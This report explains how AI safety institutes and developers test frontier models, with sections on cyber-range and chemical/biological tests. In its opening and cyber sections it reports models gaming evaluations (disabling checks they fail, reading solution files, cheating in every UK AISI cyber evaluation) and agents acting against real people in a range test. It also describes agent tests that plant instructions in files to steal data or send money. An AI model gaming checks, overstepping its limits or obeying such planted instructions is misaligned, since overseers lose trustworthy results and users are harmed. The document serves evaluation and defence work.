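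Evaluators need to keep debugging throughout testing. A model may find the answers online, disable a check it keeps failing, or open a solution file that someone left in the test environment. An evaluator who looks only at the average score would count each of these as a success. Other faults lower the score. For example, a model may misread the instructions, use the wrong format or subtly refuse the task. Evaluators can catch these problems by reading transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs, with help from automatic scanners when there are too many to read. UK AISI and CAISI have published a joint paper on how to do this.

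Evaluators should also compare their early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean that the host is running a degraded version of the model. But if they look for bugs only when the scores differ, their results will drift towards the developer's and stop being an independent check. They should look just as hard for errors when the scores agree.

### What the guidance leaves out

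The guidance doesn't cover several of the tests that matter most in high-risk domains. The Australian government's summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), lists gaps that include tests of agents, assessments by experts, propensity tests, human uplift studies, and attacks on safeguards such as a model's filters. The guidance also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result.

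There is a case for starting with automated tests, since new evaluators will probably run these first, but they are also the easiest to standardise. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some institutes have meanwhile published papers on related problems. Singapore's paper covers testing a whole product instead of the model alone. France's advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it.

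The Network based much of its guidance on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and refers readers to it for detail at almost every step. CAISI released the document as a draft in January 2026, drawing on its experience of testing models with American developers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The third part covers some of what the Network left out. Like the Network's guidance, the draft is voluntary. The Network was still citing the initial version in July.

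Another American draft, released by CAISSI on 24 November 2026 and open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers uplift studies. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for superintelligence, in line with the agency's new vocabulary. A common standard would be particularly useful here because two uplift studies can differ in their participants, the time allowed and the help given to the comparison group, as well as in the model.

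Developers have also written guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* agrees with the Network on most practical points. Both recommend that evaluators check for contamination, repeat their runs, replace saturated benchmarks and check that a low score isn't just a refusal. But the Forum lists consistent prompting techniques as a good practice, while the Network allows each model its own prompts when the aim is to find its best performance.

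This difference matters because developers use the scores to decide whether a model needs further testing. If a new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than an older one that its developer judged safe to release, the developer may conclude that the new one is safe too. If the comparison isn't reassuring, the developer tests for specific skills that experts think attackers lack, or simulates larger parts of an attack. Using the same prompts for both models keeps the comparison consistent, but prompts written for the old model may suit the new one badly. If so, the new model scores too low and the developer skips the more demanding tests. Fitting the prompts to each model is therefore the more cautious choice for this decision.

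The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* warns that small changes to a prompt can produce large changes in a score, and recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task. It also recommends testing both the model alone and the finished product, since users normally reach a model only through its safeguards. An institute's score for a model without safeguards can therefore differ widely from a company's score for the finished product, even when both are correct.

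### Attempts, budgets and chance

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of single attempts. If its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. One tester could correctly report 10% (called pass@1) and another 65% (pass@10) for the same model and task.

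The jump to 65% is correct only if the model has the same 10% chance on every task. A model could average 10% by always solving one task in ten and never solving the others. Ten attempts would then leave its score at 10%, so nobody can convert a pass@1 score into a pass@10 score without the results for each task.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University ask NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers point out that an average score cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks each time, although only the first kind of failure is easy to plan around. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, trying each task five times, and found that accuracy rose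 steadily from early 2024 to late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly.

The right measure depends on who will use the model. A hospital that acts on a model's first answer should care about pass@1 and about how bad the worst failures are. An attacker who can keep trying without getting caught needs only one success, so pass@10 may be closer to the real danger. But the attacker also has to recognise the success, which is easy when the task is to break into a computer and much harder when only one of a model's ten recipes for a chemical works. In the chemical case, pass@10 may exaggerate the risk.

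The computing budget also affects scores. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on a task. In UK AISI's cyberattack tests, larger budgets led to higher success rates, a finding the Network includes in its advice on elicitation. A low score may therefore show only that the model ran out of budget. Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much intermediate work a model does before it answers. More effort generally raises scores and costs, though the size of the effect varies by subject.

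Budgets can also distort comparisons over time. If an institute gave last year's model one million tokens per task and gives this year's model ten million, some of the apparent progress comes from the larger budget. To measure how much the model itself improved, the institute would have to rerun the old model with ten million tokens. Reporting scores at several budgets would also help, because two testers could then compare results at a budget they had both used, and readers could see whether the score was still rising at the highest one. These extra runs are expensive, and the Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

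Even with identical methods, chance can produce a gap. Go back to the scores of 48% and 56%, and suppose that the institute and the developer each drew 100 tasks at random from the same large pool. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 100 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is only slightly larger. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −6 to +22 points, so the scores do not show a real difference (they don't rule one out either). With 300 tasks each, a gap of 8 points would just reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, the testers would need about 600 tasks each.

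When two models take the same tasks, testers can learn more by comparing results task by task than by comparing total scores. Suppose model B scores 56% and model A scores 48% on the same 100 tasks. If B solved everything that A solved and eight more, B is very probably better, because two equally good models would seldom differ on eight tasks all in the same direction. If instead B solved 30 tasks that A failed, and A solved 22 that B failed, the gap is still 8 points, but chance could easily explain it. This is a good reason to share results for individual tasks, although for private tests those results may reveal something about the questions.

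NIST has developed a statistical method that uses this kind of detail. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which can separate variation between AI models from variation between questions. In AI 800-3, NIST applied the method to results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better statistics only help with chance errors. If a grader is too lenient, running 600 tasks will make the score more precise, but it will still be too high.

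### What shared software can fix

Many differences between testers are unintended results of how they wrote their code. If every institute writes its own code to send questions to a model, retry after errors and record the answers, each will introduce its own bugs. In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, its software for these jobs. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes how Inspect runs structured, repeatable tests on models from different companies, scores the results and keeps detailed logs. An evaluator can switch to another model without changing the questions or the grader.

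A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests of skills such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge. Using it saves work and makes it more likely that two testers who name the same benchmark have run the same version. The Network recommends that evaluators label versions carefully, because even a small correction to the questions or the grader can change a score.

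Independent evaluators and national institutes both use Inspect. Apollo Research tried it for three months, then retired its own software and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR contributes code to Inspect and has built a cloud platform on top of it. Both groups' results should therefore be easier to compare with UK AISI's than if each had used its own system.

Running serious tests takes more than one program, especially when the model is an agent that can execute code. In 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the equipment, with links to code where the institute has released it. It has five layers:

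- Evaluate: the software for writing and running tests, which includes Inspect.
- Isolate: secure environments that stop a model's code from doing damage elsewhere.
- Connect: a system that records and controls calls to the companies' models and keeps track of the cost.
- Run: the computers, data and other resources that researchers use every day.
- Scale: supercomputer-scale hosting for the largest open-weight models.

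The Playbook should be most useful to new institutes, which would otherwise spend months building this equipment before they tested anything. It is less useful for settling disagreements between established institutes, because two testers who both use Inspect can still choose different prompts, budgets and graders. Writing only "we used Inspect" in a report therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs.

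Testers who share a tool can also share its errors. If Inspect scored a task wrongly, UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research might all report the same wrong result, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Open code makes such errors easier to find, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Still, it helps that Singapore maintains a separate open tool, Moonshot, which the institutes used in their joint tests.

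### What happened when the institutes tested together

The Network has also run joint testing exercises, in which several institutes work on the same test. The second exercise dealt with languages, and the third, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, dealt with agents. The reports on both exercises list nine members as participants, and the United States is not among them.

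| | Languages | Agents: data leaks and fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Lead institute | Singapore | Singapore |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Test material | 699 prompts, though some languages had only part of the set | 158 tasks |
| Graders | One model, checked by people | Two models, checked by people |
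| Main measure | Share of answers that were safe and relevant | Share of tasks that the agent handled safely |

In the language exercise, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Telugu or Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they translated three sets of English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means trying to trick a model out of its safeguards.

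Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, both in widely used languages such as Mandarin Chinese and Japanese and in languages with less training data. The share of acceptable answers stayed within about 10–15% of the English result for both models. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking and strongest against intellectual property violations. The results come from two models and one run per language, so they are better evidence about the testing method than about AI models in general.

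To check how well the results repeated, the institutes ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the runs consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, to measure how much the environment affected the results. The institute and the developer in the earlier example would need this kind of check.

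Translation and grading proved harder to standardise. A prompt that keeps an English name or refers to a Japanese media figure may not be the same test in another language, even if every word is translated correctly. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so a grader that looks for an outright "no" may miss some refusals. In several languages, the models gave a warning followed by partial instructions, which graders could reasonably mark as a pass or a fail.

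Each institute marked answers in one to three languages, and most languages had few reviewers. Some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. A gap between two languages' results may therefore partly reflect a stricter reviewer, although Singapore's shared marking guide should have reduced this problem. Vij and colleagues conclude that a model can grade answers first, but that people still need to check its work, particularly when an answer is subtly harmful.

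The exercise on agents had two strands. UK AISI led the one on cyberattacks, which included analyses of prompt variations and of bugs in the test virtual machines. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the institutes were more interested in methodological problems than in the models' scores. The institutes drew tasks from seven public collections, and Kenya wrote ten more about fraud.

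Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data or send money to a stranger. A third group, used only to test for data leaks, contained innocent requests that the agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which included a password.

An agent that refused everything would pass the first group and fail the other two, because refusing an innocent request counted as a failure. This stops a useless agent from looking safe. But in the third group an agent also failed if it couldn't operate the tools, so the pass rate mixes safety with competence, which is a problem of construct validity. A more capable model with a higher pass rate might have better judgement about passwords, or it might just be better at using the tools. A reader would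 need the detailed failure categories to tell which.

The judge models were also difficult to evaluate. The institutes measured how often each model's verdict on whether an agent had passed differed from that of human reviewers. But the reviewers could consult the models' verdicts, which may have biased them towards agreement and made the models look more accurate than they were. The comparison would have been fairer if reviewers had marked the answers before seeing any verdict. One of the two judge models also officially supported only English, though the institutes used it to mark answers in all nine languages.

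In some of the original collections, a language model simulated the tools that the agent called, so the same action could produce a different response each time. Testers could not have told whether an agent behaved differently because the task was in Korean or because the tool had replied differently. The institutes therefore wrote fixed tools by hand. These only simulated actions such as sending money, which kept the tests safe and made them easier to repeat but less realistic.

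## How is cyberattack ability tested?

Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they test cyberattack ability on safe substitutes, each of which leaves out something that makes real attacks difficult. UK AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. As models improved, it moved on to short hacking puzzles and then to simulated corporate networks that a model has to take over one machine at a time.

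### From questions to simulated networks

| Test | What it measures | What a real attack adds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Knowledge of attack methods | Carrying any of them out |
| Capture-the-flag exercise | One skill at a time, on a small target | Dozens of linked steps, and targets that may have no usable flaw |
| Exploit test on real software | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | Finding the flaw, and getting past the product's other defences |
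| Tasks ranked by expert time | How much expert work a model can do alone | Much the same as for capture-the-flag, since the tasks are of that type |
| Cyber range | Planning and carrying out an attack across a network | Getting in to begin with, and defenders who respond |

The institutes still use the oldest method, probing by specialists. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, CAISI's specialists probed how well it could find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use), exploit them and choose targets. They saw only a marginal gain over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, although GPT-5.5 beat all previous GPT models on CAISI's automated tests. OpenAI reports both findings in the model's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model.

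A capture-the-flag exercise is easy to score because the model either retrieves the hidden text from its target or it doesn't. UK AISI has 96 of these "narrow" tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how it grades their difficulty. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

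Some newer benchmarks use real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the official fix, and has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones, the last of which is being able to run any code on the target. The score therefore reflects partial progress, which a pass-or-fail test would miss.

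A cyber range is a simulated network with planted weaknesses that an attacker can exploit one after another to reach a goal, such as stealing data. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would have to gain first. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. "Doing Life", a newer range, resembles "The Last Ones" but has antivirus software on every machine and some other basic defences.

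### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave the model only to vetted partners. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. This figure is an average over five runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens per run.

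The bigger change was on "The Last Ones", where Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. No earlier model had taken over the whole network. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit.

The model failed on the "Cooling Tower" range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part and never properly reached the industrial equipment. The failure is therefore little evidence of whether it could attack a factory or a power plant. This is again a problem of construct validity, because a range with many sequential steps tests the later skills only in models that get past the earlier ones.

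UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model that may still be in training. It solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The model's name hadn't changed, but an institute that had tested only the first version would have reported that no model could complete "Cooling Tower". An agreement that promises access to each new model is of little use if the developer keeps improving the model after sending a checkpoint.

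OpenAI gave UK AISI two versions of GPT-5.5, one representative of the launch model and one that refused fewer cyber requests. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level narrow tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's success rate on single attempts was 66.7%, the second highest the institute had recorded. The margins of error on the five-attempt scores are wide, at about 13 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 20 for GPT-5.4. The two scores are consistent with solving 19 and 15 out of 21 tasks, so the difference between the models may be just four tasks.

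OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, while UK AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. The institute may have tested another version or run the test again. Chance alone could also explain the difference, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and at least three times about 32% of the time. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can sometimes complete a range, but they give only a rough estimate of how often.

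UK AISI concluded that each of the two models could probably attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once it had access. The institute couldn't say whether either would succeed against a well-defended network, because its test ranges had no defenders.

### How quickly task length is growing

Labels such as "expert" are too coarse to show how fast models are improving, so UK AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each narrow task. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This is the time a human expert would need, and the model may take much more or less.

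UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that the horizon doubles about every eight months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 the institute lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any one model keeps that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate measurements of software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

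The estimate of 4.7 months is still the one to quote, since none of the posts that UK AISI had listed by 26 October 2026 announces a newer one. But it is probably too slow. The institute has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, so the comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat.)

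It isn't clear whether progress has permanently sped up or made a single leap, and this test can no longer show which. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so if a model solves every task, its horizon could be 15 hours or 150. UK AISI can calculate a horizon only because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and gives them simple tools. Without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate one, so the published horizons understate what an attacker who uses more tokens could do.

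The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. This is only roughly true, because models struggle with some quick tasks and easily complete some long ones. With so few long tasks, choosing a different six could have raised or lowered the estimate considerably.

### What the developers found in the same models

Developers and institutes mostly run different tests on the same model. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview by having it move through a simulated company's network, while Anthropic tested it on software. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card, Anthropic's headline finding was that the model could discover zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and write working exploits for them with little human steering. Both UK AISI and Anthropic found a large advance.

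OpenAI, unlike Anthropic at the time, had its own cyber ranges, so its results could be compared with UK AISI's. It tested GPT-5.5 on 15 attack scenarios, with 16 attempts at each, and counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 (93%), and GPT-5.4 passed 11. UK AISI also found GPT-5.5 stronger than its predecessor. But OpenAI's 93% is not directly comparable with UK AISI's 1 in 10, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass a 16-attempt test 81% of the time.

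In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model also had to learn how a network detected intruders and avoid detection, which UK AISI's ranges did not then test. It was locked out temporarily if it triggered too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.5's cyber ability "High", below its top level, "Critical". In multi-day searches for flaws in real, well-protected software, the model had found promising leads but never produced a complete working attack. This fits with UK AISI's view that the model could threaten weak networks.

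Some sceptics took GPT-5.5 as evidence that Anthropic had oversold Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that the two models performed equally well on several cyber benchmarks. UK AISI's narrow tasks support this, since the institute could not reliably distinguish the top scores. The later version of Mythos Preview did better on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. It solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and was the only model to complete "Cooling Tower", an industrial range. With so few attempts, the gap on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of a difference, so the main evidence for Mythos Preview's advantage is its result on "Cooling Tower".

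UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed most clearly about a later model, Claude Opus 5. UK AISI tested early checkpoints of the model on all three ranges and rated it about equal to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, and printed the institute's findings word for word alongside its own in the system card.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
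|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: furthest step on "Doing Life" (of 23) | 22 | 21 |
| Anthropic: targets with a flaw found in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Anthropic: targets with a complete exploit in the same test | 4 | 13 |
| Anthropic: working exploits for the Firefox browser (250 attempts) | 131 | 221 |

Both results can be right because the tests measure different skills. A model does well on the ranges by noticing outdated software, mistakes in settings and reused passwords, and linking them into a route through the network. Anthropic's tests also require a model to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 at this. A company worried about intruders in its network might reasonably treat the two models alike, while a browser maker has more reason to worry about Mythos 5.

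"The Last Ones" was also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. Opus 5 solved it in 8 of 10 attempts, which left a better model little room to score higher. The defended range still leaves room for improvement, since no model had completed it. Opus 5 got one step further there than any other model, but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. "Doing Life" is limited too, because nobody acts on the suspicious activity it records.

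ExploitBench comes closest to a shared test, because Anthropic, OpenAI and the two institutes have all used it, but they do not all score it the same way. Anthropic calculates the share of milestones a model reaches over three randomly chosen attempts. OpenAI counts every milestone reached in any of five attempts and gives full marks if one of them ends in a complete exploit. The two extra attempts can only raise a model's score. Anthropic's 78% for Mythos 5 therefore can't be compared directly with an OpenAI score, even though both use the same 41 flaws.

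### The models of autumn 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, was the first to give one of the company's models a Critical rating for cyber ability. OpenAI had by then dropped its capture-the-flag tests because they were saturated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects contamination. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw in V8 that it recalled. This would work as a real attack, but it is a poor measure of the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

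Contamination may have raised Astra's ExploitBench score, so OpenAI also tested it on flaws that had become public only after the period covered by its training data. Astra still wrote complete exploits far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which contamination can't explain. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The evidence for the Critical rating includes trials on a real browser and a real operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts noticed that the browser version tested lacked some protections found in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system trial, Astra broke through the system's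 protections within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, got more mixed results. Its FrontierCyber benchmark uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

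OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened" or used different targets. OpenAI also ran Astra at its highest effort setting with up to 64 helper agents, far more elicitation than most outside testers can afford. Readers can't check the targets because OpenAI is withholding the names of the products while their makers fix the flaws. This is a sensible precaution, but it means OpenAI controls the most important evidence for the rating it awarded.

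Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also gives success rates by difficulty. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that human judgments of difficulty are an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Labels based on years of experience or hours of work may have the same weakness.

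Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, also from September, wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, so that test is nearly saturated too. It produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, up from 132 for Mythos 5. Anthropic still put the model in the lower of two risk tiers because the company had not yet seen it develop new methods of attack. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own thresholds and chose most of their own tests, so OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra doesn't show that it is more dangerous than Mythos 5.1.

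An institute could compare the two models by running both through the same ranges, but neither system card includes an institute's results in its section on cyber ability. Irregular is the only outside tester in Astra's section. Institutes may still have tested the models' cyber ability, since CAISI had stopped publishing its research and a classified test would not appear in a system card. UK AISI published an evaluation of Astra on 28 September, but it covered unsanctioned behaviour in simulations. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. The public therefore has less independent evidence about the cyber ability of the autumn's strongest models than it had for GPT-5.5 in the spring.

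The tests also need work. UK AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and defences that respond in real time. Irregular's CyScenarioBench benchmark already includes defensive monitoring and simulated employees of varying alertness. Opus 5 took over "The Last Ones" in 80% of attempts but succeeded in 34% of attempts on the part of CyScenarioBench that Anthropic used. The two tests differ in more than their defences, but the gap is a reason not to treat a range score as a forecast of real break-ins. Testers must also allow for cheating and accidents. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It has also disclosed that agents in a routine range test took action against real people and organisations.

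### Kimi K3, and testing without the developer

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it in August. They gave the model two tests.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 didn't produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable models produced one for 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But it took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, the best of them in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10.

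Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison shows what each model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it. Customers of the American companies would face filters that Kimi K3 users would not.

The published assessment contains no evidence that Moonshot took part. The institutes published their first results before the planned release of the weights, so they probably used a hosted version of the model, which they could have accessed as ordinary customers or with the company's help. They reported only that the "specifics" of the hosting restricted which tests they could run. As a result, their overall rating of Kimi K3's cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the ratings of other models.

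Cooperation would have mattered less than usual in this case because the model rarely refused requests. Once a developer publishes the weights, testers can also train the model not to refuse and use as many tokens as they can afford. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. CAISI had also evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST described as only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber skills and mathematics.

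Even with the weights, testers don't know what was in the training data, which makes it hard to rule out that the model trained on the test tasks. They also don't know which prompts and tools the developer found most effective. Above all, they can test the model only after its release. If an institute finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased closed model, the developer can delay the release or add a filter. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

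### How far behind are open-weight models?

UK AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model, then counting the months between their release dates. Its July 2026 analysis used its cyber ranges and 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, a lag of four months. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months on the narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. UK AISI's overall figure of a four-to-seven-month lag is therefore more accurate for GLM-5.2 than for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

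The longer lag on the range could mean that open models lack a particular attack skill or that they lose track of long plans, but the scores can't show which. UK AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

Kimi K3 came out after the models in that analysis, but its results on "The Last Ones" allow a rough comparison.

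| Model | Weights | Released | Average steps (of 32) | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3 was about five months behind when measured by average steps, level with Opus 4.6, and a little over three months behind Mythos Preview when measured by first complete takeover. The lag in writing exploits is harder to date because testers score it differently, but Kimi K3 did not complete any, which suggests that it had not caught up with the jump in ability in April 2026. Because the lag varies by skill, defenders should plan around the skill that matters to them. For example, a firm with a small, neglected network had about three months between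 the first closed model that could take over "The Last Ones" and the first open one.

Open models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. Extra attempts don't help with a step the model can never complete, but if it completes a step one time in fifty, 70 attempts would give it about a 76% chance of at least one success.

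## How is chemical and biological capability tested?

Testers can't let a model help somebody make a real pathogen or nerve agent, so they test parts of the work, usually with harmless substitutes and often only on paper. The cheapest tests are exam questions. More expensive ones ask the model for laboratory instructions or advice on a failed experiment. The most expensive are uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Testers publish scores but keep the hazardous questions private.

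### Questions, protocols and troubleshooting

UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on chemistry and one on biology. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or similar experience answered the same questions. UK AISI's Trends Report of December 2025 compares AI models with these experts.

| Test | Experts' score | Best models in 2025 |
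|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 60% better than the experts (about 61%) |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Catching up with the biology result |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% better than the experts (about 83%) |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | Better than the experts |
| Troubleshooting from photographs (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Better than the experts for the first time in mid-2025 |

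An expert in one branch of biology may know little about another, so a model can beat the average PhD holder through breadth alone. That breadth could still help an attacker who would otherwise need several specialists.

The institute also sets long-form tasks, in which a model writes a protocol (step-by-step instructions for laboratory work). Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. They now write one in seconds, while a human expert takes several hours.

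Experiments often go wrong even with a good protocol, so evaluators test troubleshooting separately. Some questions include a photograph like one a beginner might send to a more experienced colleague, such as a petri dish that may be contaminated. Models were worse at designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the necessary pieces in online databases but often joined them in the wrong order.

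### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

A question that asks for a protocol has no single right answer, so experts write a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer must contain. UK AISI's rubric scores protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential and wouldn't work. AI models mark the answers against the rubric.

Suppose the task is to write instructions for a beginner to make and check five solutions of yellow food dye, each half as strong as the last. A simple rubric might look like this.

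| The instructions tell the beginner to | Points | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the right amounts of dye and water | 2 | Yes |
| Mix each tube before taking liquid from it | 2 | Yes |
| Compare each colour with a solution of known strength | 2 | Yes |
| Use a clean pipette tip for each tube | 1 | No |
| Measure each tube more than once | 1 | No |
| Accept only results within 5% of the target | 1 | No |
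| Start again from a named step if a tube fails | 1 | No |

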